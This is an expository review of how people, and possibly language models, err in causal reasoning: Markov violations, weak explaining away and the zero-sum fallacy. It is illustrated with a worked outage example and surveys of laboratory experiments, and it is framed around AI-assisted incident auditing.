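# Causal reasoning errors in people and language models, and their consequences for AI-assisted oversight

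## What correct causal reasoning requires

Causal reasoning is inferring what an event will lead to, what caused it, and what finding one cause implies about another. Suppose an online service has gone down, and an investigator suspects either a bad configuration change or an expired security certificate (the digital credential without which other machines refuse to connect). If the investigator finds that the certificate has expired, they should think the configuration change less likely than before. Given the causal assumptions, probability theory can be used to calculate exactly how much less likely. Psychologists have found that people regularly get this inference wrong.

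In AI-assisted oversight, the people responsible for a system now use a language model to help find out what went wrong with it. This auditor model examines the records of an incident (alerts, logs, transcripts of what other AI systems did) and names a cause or a responsible party. A person then accepts or overrules the verdict. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) argue more generally that human causal judgement suffers under fatigue and limited attention, and that a consistent machine could compensate. They have in mind high-stakes decisions in fields like law and medicine, and they leave open how well laboratory tasks capture causal reasoning under real-world uncertainty.

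### Causal Bayes nets and the Markov condition

The standard of correctness in this research is the causal Bayes net, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. An arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows may not form a loop. Real systems often contain feedback, and *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes the usual way to represent it, which is to give each moment its own variables. For example, overload at noon causes retries a minute later, and those retries cause more overload a minute after that.

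Each variable comes with a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. Multiplying the tables together gives the probability of every combination of events, which is enough to answer any question about the variables' probabilities. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl and Russell, 2010) uses a pavement as its example. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which wets the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. If all five variables are yes-or-no, a complete list of combinations needs 31 separate numbers and the net needs 11. Inference can run along the arrows or against them. A sprinkler that is on makes a wet pavement likely, and a person slipping is evidence that the pavement is wet. A wet pavement also raises the probability of rain, but learning that the sprinkler is on lowers it again. This drop in the probability of one cause of an observed effect, when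 another sufficient cause turns out to be present, is called explaining away.

The small tables are sufficient because of the Markov condition, which means that once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines a causal Bayes net as a diagram together with probabilities that satisfy this condition. What the condition implies in practice depends on the direction of the arrows, and three variables have three basic arrangements.

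In a causal chain, one event causes a second, which causes a third. For example, a configuration change makes a load balancer (the machine that distributes incoming traffic) drop connections, and the dropped connections make customers' payments fail. An investigator who learns of the change has reason to expect failed payments. Once the investigator has inspected the load balancer and knows whether it is dropping connections, the change gives no further reason to expect them, because it could affect payments only through the load balancer. Psychologists call this screening off.

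In a common-cause structure, one cause produces two effects. For example, an expired certificate breaks both logins and payments. Login complaints are therefore evidence that payments are failing too, but only until the investigator checks the certificate. After that, whether or not the certificate has expired, the two effects are independent.

A common-effect structure, or collider, has two causes that each act on one shared effect, and it reverses the pattern. The configuration change and the certificate are independent at first, so an expired certificate on an ordinary day is no evidence about configuration. They become dependent once the investigator learns of the outage or of something it produced, such as an alert. Ambuehl and colleagues illustrate this with a university that admits students for ability or for their parents' donations. Even if wealth and ability are unrelated in the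 population, a wealthy student at that university is on average less able than the others, since donations rather than ability may have secured the place. An archive of past outages is also a selected group. Two unrelated faults will look negatively related in it, because every incident in the archive needed some cause.

The chain and the common-cause structure have identical patterns of independence. Suppose a log records slow responses, high memory use and bursts of errors, and the slow responses and errors are independent once memory use is taken into account. Memory use may be causing both, or slow responses may be raising memory use, which then causes the errors. No amount of passive records can distinguish these two accounts, but an intervention can. If memory use falls when engineers speed up the responses by a method that doesn't directly affect memory, the chain is right.

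The Markov condition can also fail, and then a judgement that looks like an error may be sound. Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that the condition holds when the causes left out of the diagram are independent of one another. A common cause missing from the diagram breaks it. For example, a rushed software release might both introduce a bad configuration and interrupt the renewal of certificates, so that each fault is evidence of the other. The *Causal Models* entry gives less obvious cases. Two measures that share a component, such as two error counts that both include payment errors, will move together though neither causes the other. Coarse measurement can also leave variables correlated. If a log records traffic only as high or low, two effects of traffic will stay correlated among the "high" entries, because each gives some information about how high the traffic was.

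### The outage in numbers

The arrows show which causes matter, and leave open how they combine. The usual choice is the noisy-OR, a formula in which each cause can produce the effect independently with a certain probability. Dettki and colleagues write it for two causes as

P(E=1 | C1, C2) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m1)^C1 (1 − m2)^C2

E is the outage, C1 the bad configuration change and C2 the expired certificate, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The strength m1 is the probability that C1, when present, brings the service down, and m2 is the same probability for C2. The leak, b, is the probability that the outage occurs when none of the stated causes is present. The service stays up only if every possible cause fails to bring it down, so the formula multiplies the probabilities that each cause fails to do so and subtracts the product from 1. An absent cause has an exponent of 0, so its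 factor is 1 and doesn't change the product.

*Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes the leak as a residual category for unspecified causes. If every cause has a strength of 1 and there is no leak, the noisy-OR formula becomes the plain logical "or". For ten possible causes, the noisy-OR needs only ten strengths and a leak, while a full probability table has 1,024 rows.

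For the outage, let each fault have a base rate of 0.3 and a strength of 0.8, and let the leak be 0.1. These are invented figures, picked to keep the arithmetic easy. There are four possible situations:

| Configuration change | Certificate | Probability of this pair | Probability of an outage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Expired | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964 | 0.0868 |
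| Bad | Valid | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 | 0.1722 |
| Not bad | Expired | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 | 0.1722 |
| Not bad | Valid | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0.0490 |

The last column adds up to 0.4802, the overall probability of an outage. Every other result comes from keeping the rows that fit the evidence and calculating what share of their total probability belongs to rows with a bad configuration change.

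- Given only the outage, all four rows remain. The share is (0.0868 + 0.1722) / 0.4802 = 0.54.
- If the certificate has expired, only the two "expired" rows remain. The share is 0.0868 / (0.0868 + 0.1722) = 0.34.
- If the certificate is valid, the share is 0.1722 / (0.1722 + 0.0490) = 0.78.

The outage raises the probability of a bad configuration change from 0.30 to 0.54, and finding an expired certificate lowers it most of the way back. It stays above 0.30 because an expired certificate only sometimes brings the service down. Cruz and colleagues note that the probability returns fully to the base rate only when the discovered cause was certain to produce the effect. If the certificate is ruled out instead, a bad configuration change becomes more likely, because the outage must still have a cause. They call this increase augmentation. The probability reaches only 0.78 because the leak allows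 for a cause that isn't on the list.

The probability of a bad change also depends on what is known about the outage. If the service certainly stayed up, the probability falls to 0.08, whatever the state of the certificate. Under the noisy-OR, the two causes stay independent when the effect is absent, so this case is a useful test of whether somebody is treating them as independent. Indirect evidence of an outage weakens the pattern. If the only evidence is an alert that fires in 90 per cent of outages and 10 per cent of quiet periods, the three figures become 0.49, 0.33 and 0.64.

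All these figures concern whether the bad change was present. For blame, it often matters more whether the change made the difference. Pearl and Russell point out that probabilities and arrows alone cannot determine what would have happened without a cause. That takes a functional model, in which a rule determines each effect from its causes and some unobserved chance events. The noisy-OR supplies such a model if each cause present either "fires" or does not. Suppose both faults were present and the service went down. Undoing the configuration change would have prevented the outage only if that change fired and neither the certificate nor the leak did, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.144. Dividing by the 0.964 probability of an outage gives a 0.15 chance that undoing the change would have prevented the outage that occurred. If the certificate had been valid, that chance would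 be 0.72 / 0.82, or 0.88. An investigator can therefore be sure that somebody made a bad change and still have little reason to think that undoing it would have prevented the outage.

### When explaining away is the wrong inference

Explaining away is correct under the noisy-OR with independent causes, but it does not hold in general. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, also analysed the opposite pattern, in which confirming one cause raises belief in another. They traced the difference to product synergy, a property of how the causes interact.

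Ambuehl and colleagues state the condition using a ratio, the probability of the effect when the first cause is present divided by its probability when that cause is absent. Independent causes explain each other away if this ratio is smaller when the second cause is present than when it is absent. In the outage example, the ratio for a bad change is 0.82 / 0.1 = 8.2 with a valid certificate and 0.964 / 0.82 = 1.18 with an expired one. Observing an outage therefore multiplies the odds of a bad change by about eight if the certificate is valid, but only by about 1.2 if it has expired.

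Explaining away reverses when two causes are needed together to produce an effect. Suppose the configuration change sends traffic to a backup server that is harmless unless its certificate has expired. An investigator who finds an expired certificate should suspect the configuration change more, because the certificate could not have brought the service down by itself. If the two causes together have a strength of 0.8 and everything else stays the same, the discovery raises the probability of a bad change from 0.58 to 0.78. When causes merely strengthen each other, explaining away is weaker but may still occur.

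Correlated causes are another exception. Cruz and colleagues use a fictional disease, Ling fever, which several types of mosquito carry. A patient who has the fever and learns of a bite from one type should normally think a bite from another type less likely. But if the two types rarely bite and almost always bite together when they do, the first bite makes the second more likely. A weaker correlation would only make the decrease in probability smaller. Whether the probability rises or falls depends on how strong the correlation is compared with the causes' base rates and strengths.

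A hidden third cause can reverse the inference even when no two causes cooperate in the ordinary sense. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, built an example with causes a, b and x. When x is present, the effect has a probability of 0.99 with both a and b, 0.8 with either one and 0.6 with neither. When x is absent, the probabilities are 0.99, 0.2 and 0. In both situations a and b explain each other away. If x is unknown, with even odds of being present, the averaged probabilities are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.3. The ratio of the effect's probability with a to its probability without a then rises from 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67 when b is absent to 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 when b is present, so finding b is evidence for a. Druzdzel and Henrion also proved that this reversal cannot happen under a noisy-OR, with or without a leak. That is reassuring for anyone who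 has good grounds to use the formula, but choosing it amounts to assuming that hidden causes don't produce such reversals.

Someone who knows a subject may assume any of these exceptions in a problem whose author meant to exclude them. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) raises this possibility for language models. A model that knows the field may infer a link between two causes, or treat them as interacting, and its answers would then depart from the simple standard for a legitimate reason.

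### Two scores and a single bias behind them

The tasks that Dettki and colleagues gave to models come from earlier research on people. They describe two independent causes of one effect but omit the base rates and the strengths of the causes, so no single probability is the right answer to any question. The description does determine how the answers to different questions should relate to each other. Experimenters need a measure that works without the missing numbers, and two scores measure this pattern.

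The explaining-away score is P(C1 | E, not C2) − P(C1 | E, C2). Given that the effect occurred, it measures how much stronger belief in the first cause is when the second is absent than when it is present. For the outage, it is 0.78 − 0.34, or 0.44. This is larger than the drop from 0.54 to 0.34 because it also includes the rise from 0.54 to 0.78 when the investigator rules the certificate out. A score of zero or less means no explaining away. The correct score depends on base rates, causal strengths and leak, so a higher positive score is not necessarily better.

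A Markov violation is a judgement that treats two variables as linked when the Markov condition makes them independent. For two independent causes, C1 and C2, the violation score is |P(C1 | C2) − P(C1 | not C2)|, judged with no information about the effect. The correct score is zero, as in the outage example, where both terms are 0.30. Because real judgements are a little noisy, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) counted a violation only when the score exceeded 0.05. The score is an absolute value, so it doesn't show the direction of the error. A reasoner who thinks, before knowing of any outage, that an expired certificate makes a bad change more likely can score the same as one who thinks it makes a bad change less likely.

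Dettki also warns against treating a low leak as the mark of good reasoning on these tasks. The prompts did not specify whether models should ignore or consider unmentioned causes, and where such causes are a real possibility, it is better to assume a leak above zero.

One bias could distort both scores. Rehder and Waldmann, in *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, attribute people's departures from the standard to an associative bias, also called the rich-get-richer principle. This is the tendency to think a variable is more likely to be present when more of the other variables are present, whatever the direction of causation. Someone who reasons this way expects faults to occur together. Before any outage, an expired certificate makes them more suspicious of the configuration, which is a Markov violation. After an outage, the same bias reduces the drop in suspicion that explaining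 away requires, and a strong enough bias would eliminate it. If the bias added 0.10 to the judgement whenever the certificate had expired and subtracted 0.10 whenever it was valid, the Markov-violation score would rise from 0 to 0.20 and the explaining-away score would fall from 0.44 to 0.24.

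## Experiments on people

Most of the evidence for an associative bias comes from one kind of laboratory task. Participants learn a small, made-up causal network, then estimate how likely one of its variables is, given the values of the others.

### The standard task

In *Testing a Process Model of Causal Reasoning With Inhibitory Causal Links*, Rehder and Davis (2021) ran a typical version with 72 students at New York University. Each student first read several screens about an economy, a weather system or a society with three variables, each of which had two possible values. In the economics version, interest rates were low or normal, trade deficits were small or normal, and retirement savings were high or normal. The weather version used ozone, air pressure and humidity, and the sociology version used urbanisation, interest in religion and social mobility.

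The screens also described two causal links, with a short mechanism for each and a diagram of the arrows. One link, for example, was that low interest rates cause small trade deficits, because cheap borrowing lets firms invest in modern manufacturing and export low-cost products. The students then took a multiple-choice test of their understanding. They could go back to the screens during the test, but if they did, they had to retake the questions they had missed.

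The student then answered 24 questions in random order. Each gave the values of one or two variables and asked how likely another was to have a particular value. For example, a question might ask how likely an economy with low interest rates and a normal trade deficit is to have high retirement savings. The student answered by moving a marker along a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The causal links stayed on the lower half of the screen throughout, so forgetting them could not explain a wrong answer.

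Experimenters choose unfamiliar content because a person asked about smoking and lung cancer can answer from memory without using the network. Few students have firm views on whether trade deficits affect retirement savings. Experimenters also vary the direction of the links from one participant to the next, so that some learn that low interest rates cause high savings and others learn that high interest rates do. In *Comparing Mediation Inferences and Explaining Away Inferences on Three Variable Causal Structures*, Derringer and Rottman (2018) explain that if every link ran from "high" to "high", a habit of matching words would look like an error about causes. Suppose instead that a participant has learned that high interest rates cause large trade deficits, which cause low retirement savings. The typical error is to think high interest rates are more likely when savings are low than when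 they are high, even though the size of the deficit is already known. This error follows the links the participant learned, whereas matching words would produce the opposite answer.

The description usually omits base rates and causal strengths, so experimenters can check only the pattern of the answers. A low explaining-away score is therefore hard to interpret, because the participant may have assumed that the causes are weak. In the outage example, reducing the strength of both faults from 0.8 to 0.1 lowers the correct score from 0.44 to 0.07. Markov violations are less ambiguous. Once a student knows the interest rate, no base rates or causal strengths would justify changing the rating for savings because of the trade deficit.

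### Networks described and networks seen

Rehder and Waldmann tested whether the errors depend on how people learn about a network. Their 2017 article reports two experiments with 144 undergraduates each, one on a common-effect structure and the other on a common-cause structure. Marchant, Puebla and colleagues (2024), in *Rationally uncertain*, reanalysed the results and describe the three conditions:

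- In the description-only condition, students read which variables caused which, and by what mechanism.
- In the data-only condition, they saw sample cases that gave the values of all three variables, and learned nothing else about the causal structure. There were 27 cases in the common-effect experiment and 33 in the common-cause experiment.
- In the combined condition, they had both the description and the cases.

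All the students then rated eight kinds of probability on a slider from 0 to 100. For the common-effect structure, three of the ratings were of how likely one cause was when the effect was present and the other cause was present, absent or unknown. Two more tested whether students treated the causes as independent when they knew nothing about the effect. The other three were of how likely the effect was.

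The correct amount of explaining away can be calculated from the data. The experimenters generated the common-effect cases from a base rate of 0.32 and a strength of 0.83 for each cause, with a leak of 0.12. If the expected numbers are rounded to 27 whole cases, the effect occurs in 14: three with both causes, five with each cause alone and one with neither. Among these 14, one cause is present in three of the eight cases where the other is present, and in five of the six where the other is absent. The difference is 0.46, which matches the correct amount Derringer and Rottman report. The students' ratings differed by only about 0.15 in one condition and 0.25 in another.

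Explaining away was too weak in all three conditions. The shortfall was largest when students had only a description and smallest when they had only data. Markov violations in the common-cause experiment followed the same order. Derringer and Rottman reported violations of 0.06 and 0.15 in two of the conditions. Students also committed Markov violations in the common-effect experiment, rating one cause as more likely when the other was present before they knew anything about the effect.

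Rehder and Waldmann concluded that drawing attention to causal structure strengthens the rich-get-richer principle. The weak explaining away in the description-only condition could instead have arisen because those students had no way to learn how strong the causes were. But this cannot explain the Markov violations, which are errors at any strength, or the combined condition, where students had data and still departed further from the standard than those who had data alone. Students in the data-only group, with no arrows to think about, may have answered by recalling how often similar cases had occurred. Their smaller errors could then reflect a decent memory for frequencies and little causal reasoning.

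### Learning case by case, for money

Rottman and Hastie (2015), in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, tried to remove common reasons for error by giving people a diagram of the causal structure, the data, and a bonus for accuracy. In their first study, 51 undergraduates at the University of Chicago played physiologists who measured three quantities in the body, such as three neurotransmitter levels. For each of three structures (a chain, a common cause and a common effect), the students saw 32 healthy people one at a time, with each quantity marked high or low. The instructions told them to ignore what they knew of physiology and to assume that no other variable mattered. Each question then asked how many of 20 new people would have a high level of one quantity, and every correct answer earned 8 cents.

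The Markov violations persisted. In the chain, the probability that one end variable was high, given that the middle one was high, should have been 0.75 whether the other end was high or low. The students' average estimate was 0.78 when the other end was high and 0.59 when it was low. For the common cause, the correct answer was also 0.75, and the corresponding averages were 0.77 and 0.65. Most of the error came from estimates that were too low when the variables disagreed.

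Explaining away did not appear at all. The common-effect data had no leak: among the 32 cases, the effect was never high when both causes were low. So a student who knew that the effect was high and one cause was low could be certain that the other cause was high. Here are the averages beside the correct answers:

| What the student knew, besides the high effect | Correct probability of the first cause | Average answer |
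|---|---|---|
| The other cause was high | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Nothing about the other cause | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| The other cause was low | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Learning that the other cause was high should have lowered the students' estimate from 0.71 to 0.60. Instead, their average rose from 0.59 to 0.70, a reliable difference. Ruling out the other cause did raise the estimate, but it remained far below certainty. When they knew nothing about the effect, the students correctly treated the two causes as independent, with averages of 0.52 and 0.51, whereas Rehder and Waldmann's students had seen a link.

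Rottman and Hastie also ran a version with more extreme probabilities, in which people explained away more, but still too little. Their answers changed with the numbers, which showed that they were attending to the data.

A second study, with 50 undergraduates, replaced high and low with values from 0 to 100. There was reason to expect better performance with numbers. If a child's IQ were the average of the parents', for example, and the child scored 100 and the mother 120, the father would have to score 80, and it's fairly easy to see that the parents must lie on opposite sides of the child. The study measured explaining away with a regression weight, which is how far the estimate of one cause moves for each one-point increase in the other when the effect is held fixed. The correct weight was −0.80. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the students' weight ran from −0.42 to −0.14, so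 they explained away, but at best about half as much as they should have. Only five of the 50 had a weight below −0.80. Markov violations persisted for the common cause but were not statistically detectable for the chain. This time the students also linked the two causes when they knew nothing about the effect.

Derringer and Rottman removed more sources of bias. They recruited 230 people in the United States through an online labour market and showed them 55 to 58 invented microbes per structure, with features such as long or short cilia. They didn't tell participants which features were related or which caused which. Participants predicted each microbe's features before seeing them and earned small bonuses for accuracy. In data that fitted a chain or a common cause, the two crucial probabilities were 0.83 and 0.80, close to the equality that the Markov condition requires. The participants'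 averages were 0.75 and 0.52.

This gap of 0.23 is larger than either figure quoted from Rehder and Waldmann, and participants had no description of the network. Describing a network may well make the error worse within a single experiment, but people also make it when they learn only from examples. Differences in task, population and data prevent a direct comparison of the two studies.

The common-effect data came in two versions. When each cause had a base rate of about 0.4, explaining away should have been 0.35 but was 0.09. When the causes were rarer, with a base rate of about 0.13, it should have been 0.46, but participants judged a cause more likely when the other cause was present (0.66) than when it was absent (0.55). Rottman and Hastie had suggested that people might explain away properly when causes are very rare or very strong. Rarity did not help here, although participants had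 little to learn from, since only one of the 57 microbes had both causes and the effect.

### How large and how common the errors are

Rehder (2014), in *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning*, reports five experiments in which adults had a "small but tenacious" tendency to violate the Markov condition. They often showed the associative bias, though they reasoned causally in other respects. In some tests of explaining away, as Rottman and Hastie describe them, participants chose which of two situations made a cause more likely instead of giving a rating. For example, the other cause might be absent in one situation and its state unknown in the other. People either tended to choose the wrong situation or showed no clear preference. Rottman and Hastie called this the strongest evidence on explaining away at the time, because of its careful controls.

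Deadlines did not affect the associative tendency in Rehder's experiments. If the tendency came from hasty intuition, time pressure should have increased it, so Rehder inferred that people sometimes reach the associative answer by careful thought.

The table gives the sizes of the errors on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative figure for explaining away means people reasoned in the wrong direction.

| Study | How people learned the network | Markov violation | Explaining away (correct amount in brackets) |
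|---|---|---|---|
| Rehder and Waldmann | Description, data or both | 0.06 and 0.15 in two conditions | About 0.15 and 0.25 in two conditions (0.46) |
| Rottman and Hastie, first study | Diagram and 32 cases | 0.19 for the chain, 0.12 for the common cause | −0.01 (0.40) |
| Derringer and Rottman | 55 to 58 cases, no description | 0.23, of which the data justified 0.03 | 0.09 (0.35) with common causes, −0.11 (0.46) with rare ones |

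Derringer and Rottman's survey of the literature includes two further sets of results. In an experiment from Rottman and Hastie's longer 2016 article, people explained away by 0.17 when the correct amount was 0.67. In a 2013 experiment that also let people learn from cases, Park and Sloman found Markov violations of 0.19 and 0.21 for some judgements and of −0.01 and 0.01 for others. They wanted to know whether people respect the Markov condition better when the links in a network work by different mechanisms, which bears on why the error occurs.

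Explaining away was too weak in every condition of Rehder and Waldmann's experiment, in Rottman and Hastie's study with continuous values, and in one of Derringer and Rottman's two versions. It was absent in Rottman and Hastie's study with high and low values, reversed in Derringer and Rottman's version with rare causes, and reversed or unclear in Rehder's choice tests. None of these experiments found people explaining away by the full correct amount on average. Rottman and Hastie's 2014 review had also found reversals. Markov violations are smaller than the errors in explaining away, and more consistent. Rehder's *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025) counts more than a dozen studies that observed them.

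The newest experiments show that the size and even the direction of a violation depend on whether the network's links make effects more likely or prevent them. When Rehder and Davis described one of a cause's two links as preventing its effect, the violation reversed, and people thought one effect less likely when the other was present. In the 2025 experiment, 112 students learned a network in which one cause had two effects, which both caused a fourth variable. The average violation was 9.6 points out of 100 when every link made its effect more likely, but about 2.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when one of the four links was preventive. Rehder had predicted this from a theory of how people mentally sample possible situations. An associative bias that only counted how many variables are present would not produce the reversal. People seem to favour combinations that fit the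 links they have learned. When every link makes its effect more likely, those are the combinations where all the variables are present or all are absent.

The average size of these errors is clearer than how many people make them. In Rottman and Hastie's first study, 44 of the 51 students gave higher answers when the irrelevant variable was present. The difference was statistically significant for 19 of them, where chance would produce one or two. Rehder, by contrast, found that about a quarter of participants made about 60 per cent of the associative errors. These findings can both be true if most people lean slightly towards the error and a minority commit it heavily, in which case an average violation of 0.10 would describe few people.

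### The zero-sum fallacy

People also make an opposite kind of error by treating rival causes as mutually exclusive. Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado (2019), in *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation*, showed that people tend to dismiss evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well, because they reason as if evidence for one explanation must count against the other.

In the outage example, an outage has a probability of 0.82 if the only fault is a bad configuration change, and the same probability if the only fault is an expired certificate. An outage still raises the probability of each fault from 0.30 to 0.54, because it is much less likely when neither fault is present. Someone who commits the zero-sum fallacy would say that the outage supports neither fault, because it fits both equally. That would be correct only if exactly one of them had to be present, but it is possible that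 both are, or neither.

In the first experiment, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cross-Examining Our “Fixed Pie” Approach to Truth*, 49 people judged four scenarios. In one, Ann takes a chemical test that comes out positive 94 per cent of the time if she has handled explosives, and just as often if she has handled a deck of cards, as she says she did. People who saw a positive result correctly said it supported the claim about explosives on only 40 per cent of trials, and said they could not tell on a similar share. People who saw a negative result and judged whether it supported the claim that she had not handled explosives were right more than 80 per cent of the time.

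In a second experiment, 193 people rated how confident they were in their answers about an athlete who tests positive for steroids, when a soy drink could have caused the same result. Those who answered "cannot tell" were as confident as those who answered correctly, so they apparently believed the result was irrelevant and were not just confused about how to read it. Telling people that the athlete might have taken neither substance helped only slightly. In a third experiment, with 201 people, giving the rate of false positives made no meaningful difference.

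The error has had consequences in court. Pilditch and his co-authors discuss a man convicted of a shooting partly because of a single particle of firearm residue in his coat pocket. A court overturned the conviction after the defence argued that the particle was equally likely to have come from mishandling by the police. The particle did not favour either explanation over the other, but it could still have been weak evidence that he fired the gun, because the two explanations could both have been true or both false.

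George and Madsen (2023), in *Competing causal debates and the influence of source credibility on belief revision*, failed to reproduce the original experiment with 16 people, a sample small enough to miss a real effect. They found the fallacy with 53 people and different scenarios, and again with 101 people when they added statements about how credible the sources were. *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?* (2021) reports that people in legal cases changed their beliefs in the right direction but by the wrong amounts. The fallacy could explain why people gave evidence too little or too much weight. Lagnado (2021), in *Competing Causes*, reports that both legal experts and lay people commit the fallacy.

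It also affects which evidence people look for. In *Zero-sum reasoning in information selection* (Pilditch, Liefgreen and Lagnado, 2019), 180 people chose between two tests for a suspected cause, in scenarios about arson, wildlife, brain tumours and cyberattacks. The first test could also come out positive because of a named alternative cause. The second had no named alternative, only a stated false-positive rate. In one arrangement, both tests detected the suspected cause 80 per cent of the time, and the alternative cause had a base rate of 10 per cent. If the suspected cause was absent, the first test would come out positive about 9 per cent of the time. For half of the participants, the second test would do so 20 per cent of the time, which made the first test the better choice.

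Across both halves in that arrangement, participants chose the test with the named alternative 23 per cent of the time. Under a model based on their own estimates of the base rates, they would have chosen it 67 per cent of the time. They also underused the test without a named alternative when both causes had a base rate of 50 per cent, choosing it in only 59 per cent of cases, compared with 96 per cent under the model. Their choices varied much less with the base rates than they should have. An investigator who reasoned like this might skip an informative check because its result could have another explanation.

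The findings that people link independent causes and that they treat them as rivals are compatible, because the experiments test judgments made at different points. Tests of the zero-sum fallacy measure whether people think an effect supports a cause before the alternative has been confirmed or excluded, while tests of explaining away measure how they judge one cause after the other has been confirmed. A person could see an outage and not suspect the configuration change, then fail to lower their suspicion of it after learning that the certificate had expired. None of these studies tested the same people on both questions, so they cannot show whether the same individuals make both errors.

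Rottman and Hastie had considered a version of the zero-sum idea, which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross suggested in 1980. In this version, people treat possible causes as competitors, so believing more in one makes them believe less in another. People who did this consistently would explain away too much. The students with continuous values lowered their estimates of one cause as the other rose, but most lowered them too little.

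### What students and sliders can show

Participants' use of the scale can distort the results, because people are known to give conservative answers, closer to 50 per cent than the data justify. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (2024) lists this as a third standard error, alongside Markov violations and failures to explain away. Derringer and Rottman's participants gave an average of 0.70 for one simple prediction that should have been 0.83. If everyone halved the distance between the correct answer and 50 per cent, the explaining away in Rottman and Hastie's first study would fall from 0.40 to 0.20, even if they all understood how causes compete. Weak explaining away alone is therefore poor evidence of an associative bias. Markov violations and reversals are better evidence, because this compression keeps equal answers equal and unequal answers in the same order. Rehder's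 choice tests avoid the problem because they do not use a scale.

An average rating can also hide how individuals answered. Derringer and Rottman found that ratings were widely spread, often with peaks at 0, 50 and 100 per cent. An average of 62 per cent may therefore combine people who were certain with people who answered 50 because they had no idea. The same person's answers also vary. In *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked each participant four versions of each of six kinds of question, in each of five subject areas. This repetition helps separate a person's stable beliefs from noise.

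Most participants were undergraduates at selective American universities, and those recruited online were paid volunteers doing short tasks. Experimenters deliberately chose topics that participants had no special knowledge of. The experiments can therefore show how people reason from a causal structure alone, but they give little indication of how often an experienced engineer misjudges a real outage, because engineers know their systems' usual faults and can run further checks. Rottman and Hastie suggest that concrete mechanisms and rules of thumb from a particular field might help people explain away. Their example is a doctor who assumes that two rare diseases almost never occur together. But that rule would lead the doctor to commit the zero-sum fallacy when a patient has both.

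## Why people make these errors, and whether they are errors

The rich-get-richer principle describes the direction of people's errors but not the mental process that produces them. Some psychologists have proposed a process that would give correct answers if people ran it for longer. Others argue that many of the answers are already reasonable, because people have in mind a more detailed causal model than the experimenter's diagram.

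### The mutation sampler

Davis and Rehder, in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning* (2020), proposed that people think about concrete cases instead of calculating with probabilities. To judge how likely a bad configuration change is, someone would imagine one possible state of the service after another, then answer according to how often the change appeared. They call this procedure the mutation sampler because each new state differs from the previous one in only one variable. It is a version of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method for approximating probabilities that are hard to calculate directly.

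The outage network has eight possible states, since the configuration change, the expired certificate and the outage can each be present or absent. The sampler works as follows:

1. Start, with even odds, from the state where all three are present or the state where all three are absent.
2. Pick one variable at random and imagine the state with that variable switched.
3. If the new state is at least as probable as the current one, move to it. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the new state's probability divided by the current one's. Otherwise stay, and count the current state again.
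4. Stop after a small number of states, on the order of a dozen, and answer from the frequencies.

With the figures used earlier, the all-absent state has a probability of 0.441, and the state with a bad change, no outage and a valid certificate has a probability of 0.038, so the sampler accepts a move from the first to the second only 9 per cent of the time. From the all-present state (0.087), it always accepts a move that removes one of the faults, because the resulting state is about twice as probable. The sampler compares only two states at a time, so the reasoner never needs the whole table of probabilities.

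After thousands of steps the frequencies would approach the correct probabilities from any starting point, but a short run stays close to where it began. The table shows the answers implied by the average frequencies over many runs, counting the starting state as the first state of each run.

| Evidence about the outage and the certificate | Probability of a bad change, 4 states | 12 states | Correct |
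|---|---|---|---|
| Outage unknown, certificate expired | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Outage unknown, certificate valid | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Outage, certificate expired | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Outage, certificate valid | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

In runs of four states, the all-present state makes up 22 per cent of the sample, although its true probability is 9 per cent. This surplus makes the two faults appear to occur together, which is a Markov violation of 0.35. It also lowers the explaining-away score from 0.44 to about 0.2, because it adds cases in which an outage, an expired certificate and a bad change all occur. In runs of twelve states, the violation shrinks to 0.12 and the explaining-away score rises to 0.34.

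Davis and Rehder argue that people start from these two states, everything present or everything absent, because they are easy to think of. When every cause makes its effect more likely, both states fit all the links, whatever their strength or direction. They are also often the most probable states, and Davis and Rehder calculated that starting there often gives more accurate answers for the same number of samples. If Davis and Rehder are right, the errors result from a sensible shortcut.

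Thinking in concrete cases would not by itself produce Markov violations. In mental model theory, an older proposal associated with the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, people list the possibilities that a causal statement allows and count them. Rehder (2024), in the supplemental materials for *Extending a Rational Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, applied this to one cause with two effects. If the effects can also have other causes, there are five possibilities. Each effect is present in three of the five, and in two of the three that contain the other, so each is evidence for the other, as it should be. But once the reasoner knows that the cause is present, only the possibility with both effects remains, so learning about one effect doesn't change the probability of the other. The theory therefore wrongly predicts that people will respect the Markov condition here.

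### Tests of the sampler

Davis and Rehder compared the sampler with standard causal Bayes nets on data from more than 1,700 participants, and the sampler matched participants' answers more closely. It has some advantage because it has an extra adjustable number, the length of the run. When Davis and Rehder asked people to produce cases they thought were representative of a causal network, the cases contained the distortions that the sampler predicts.

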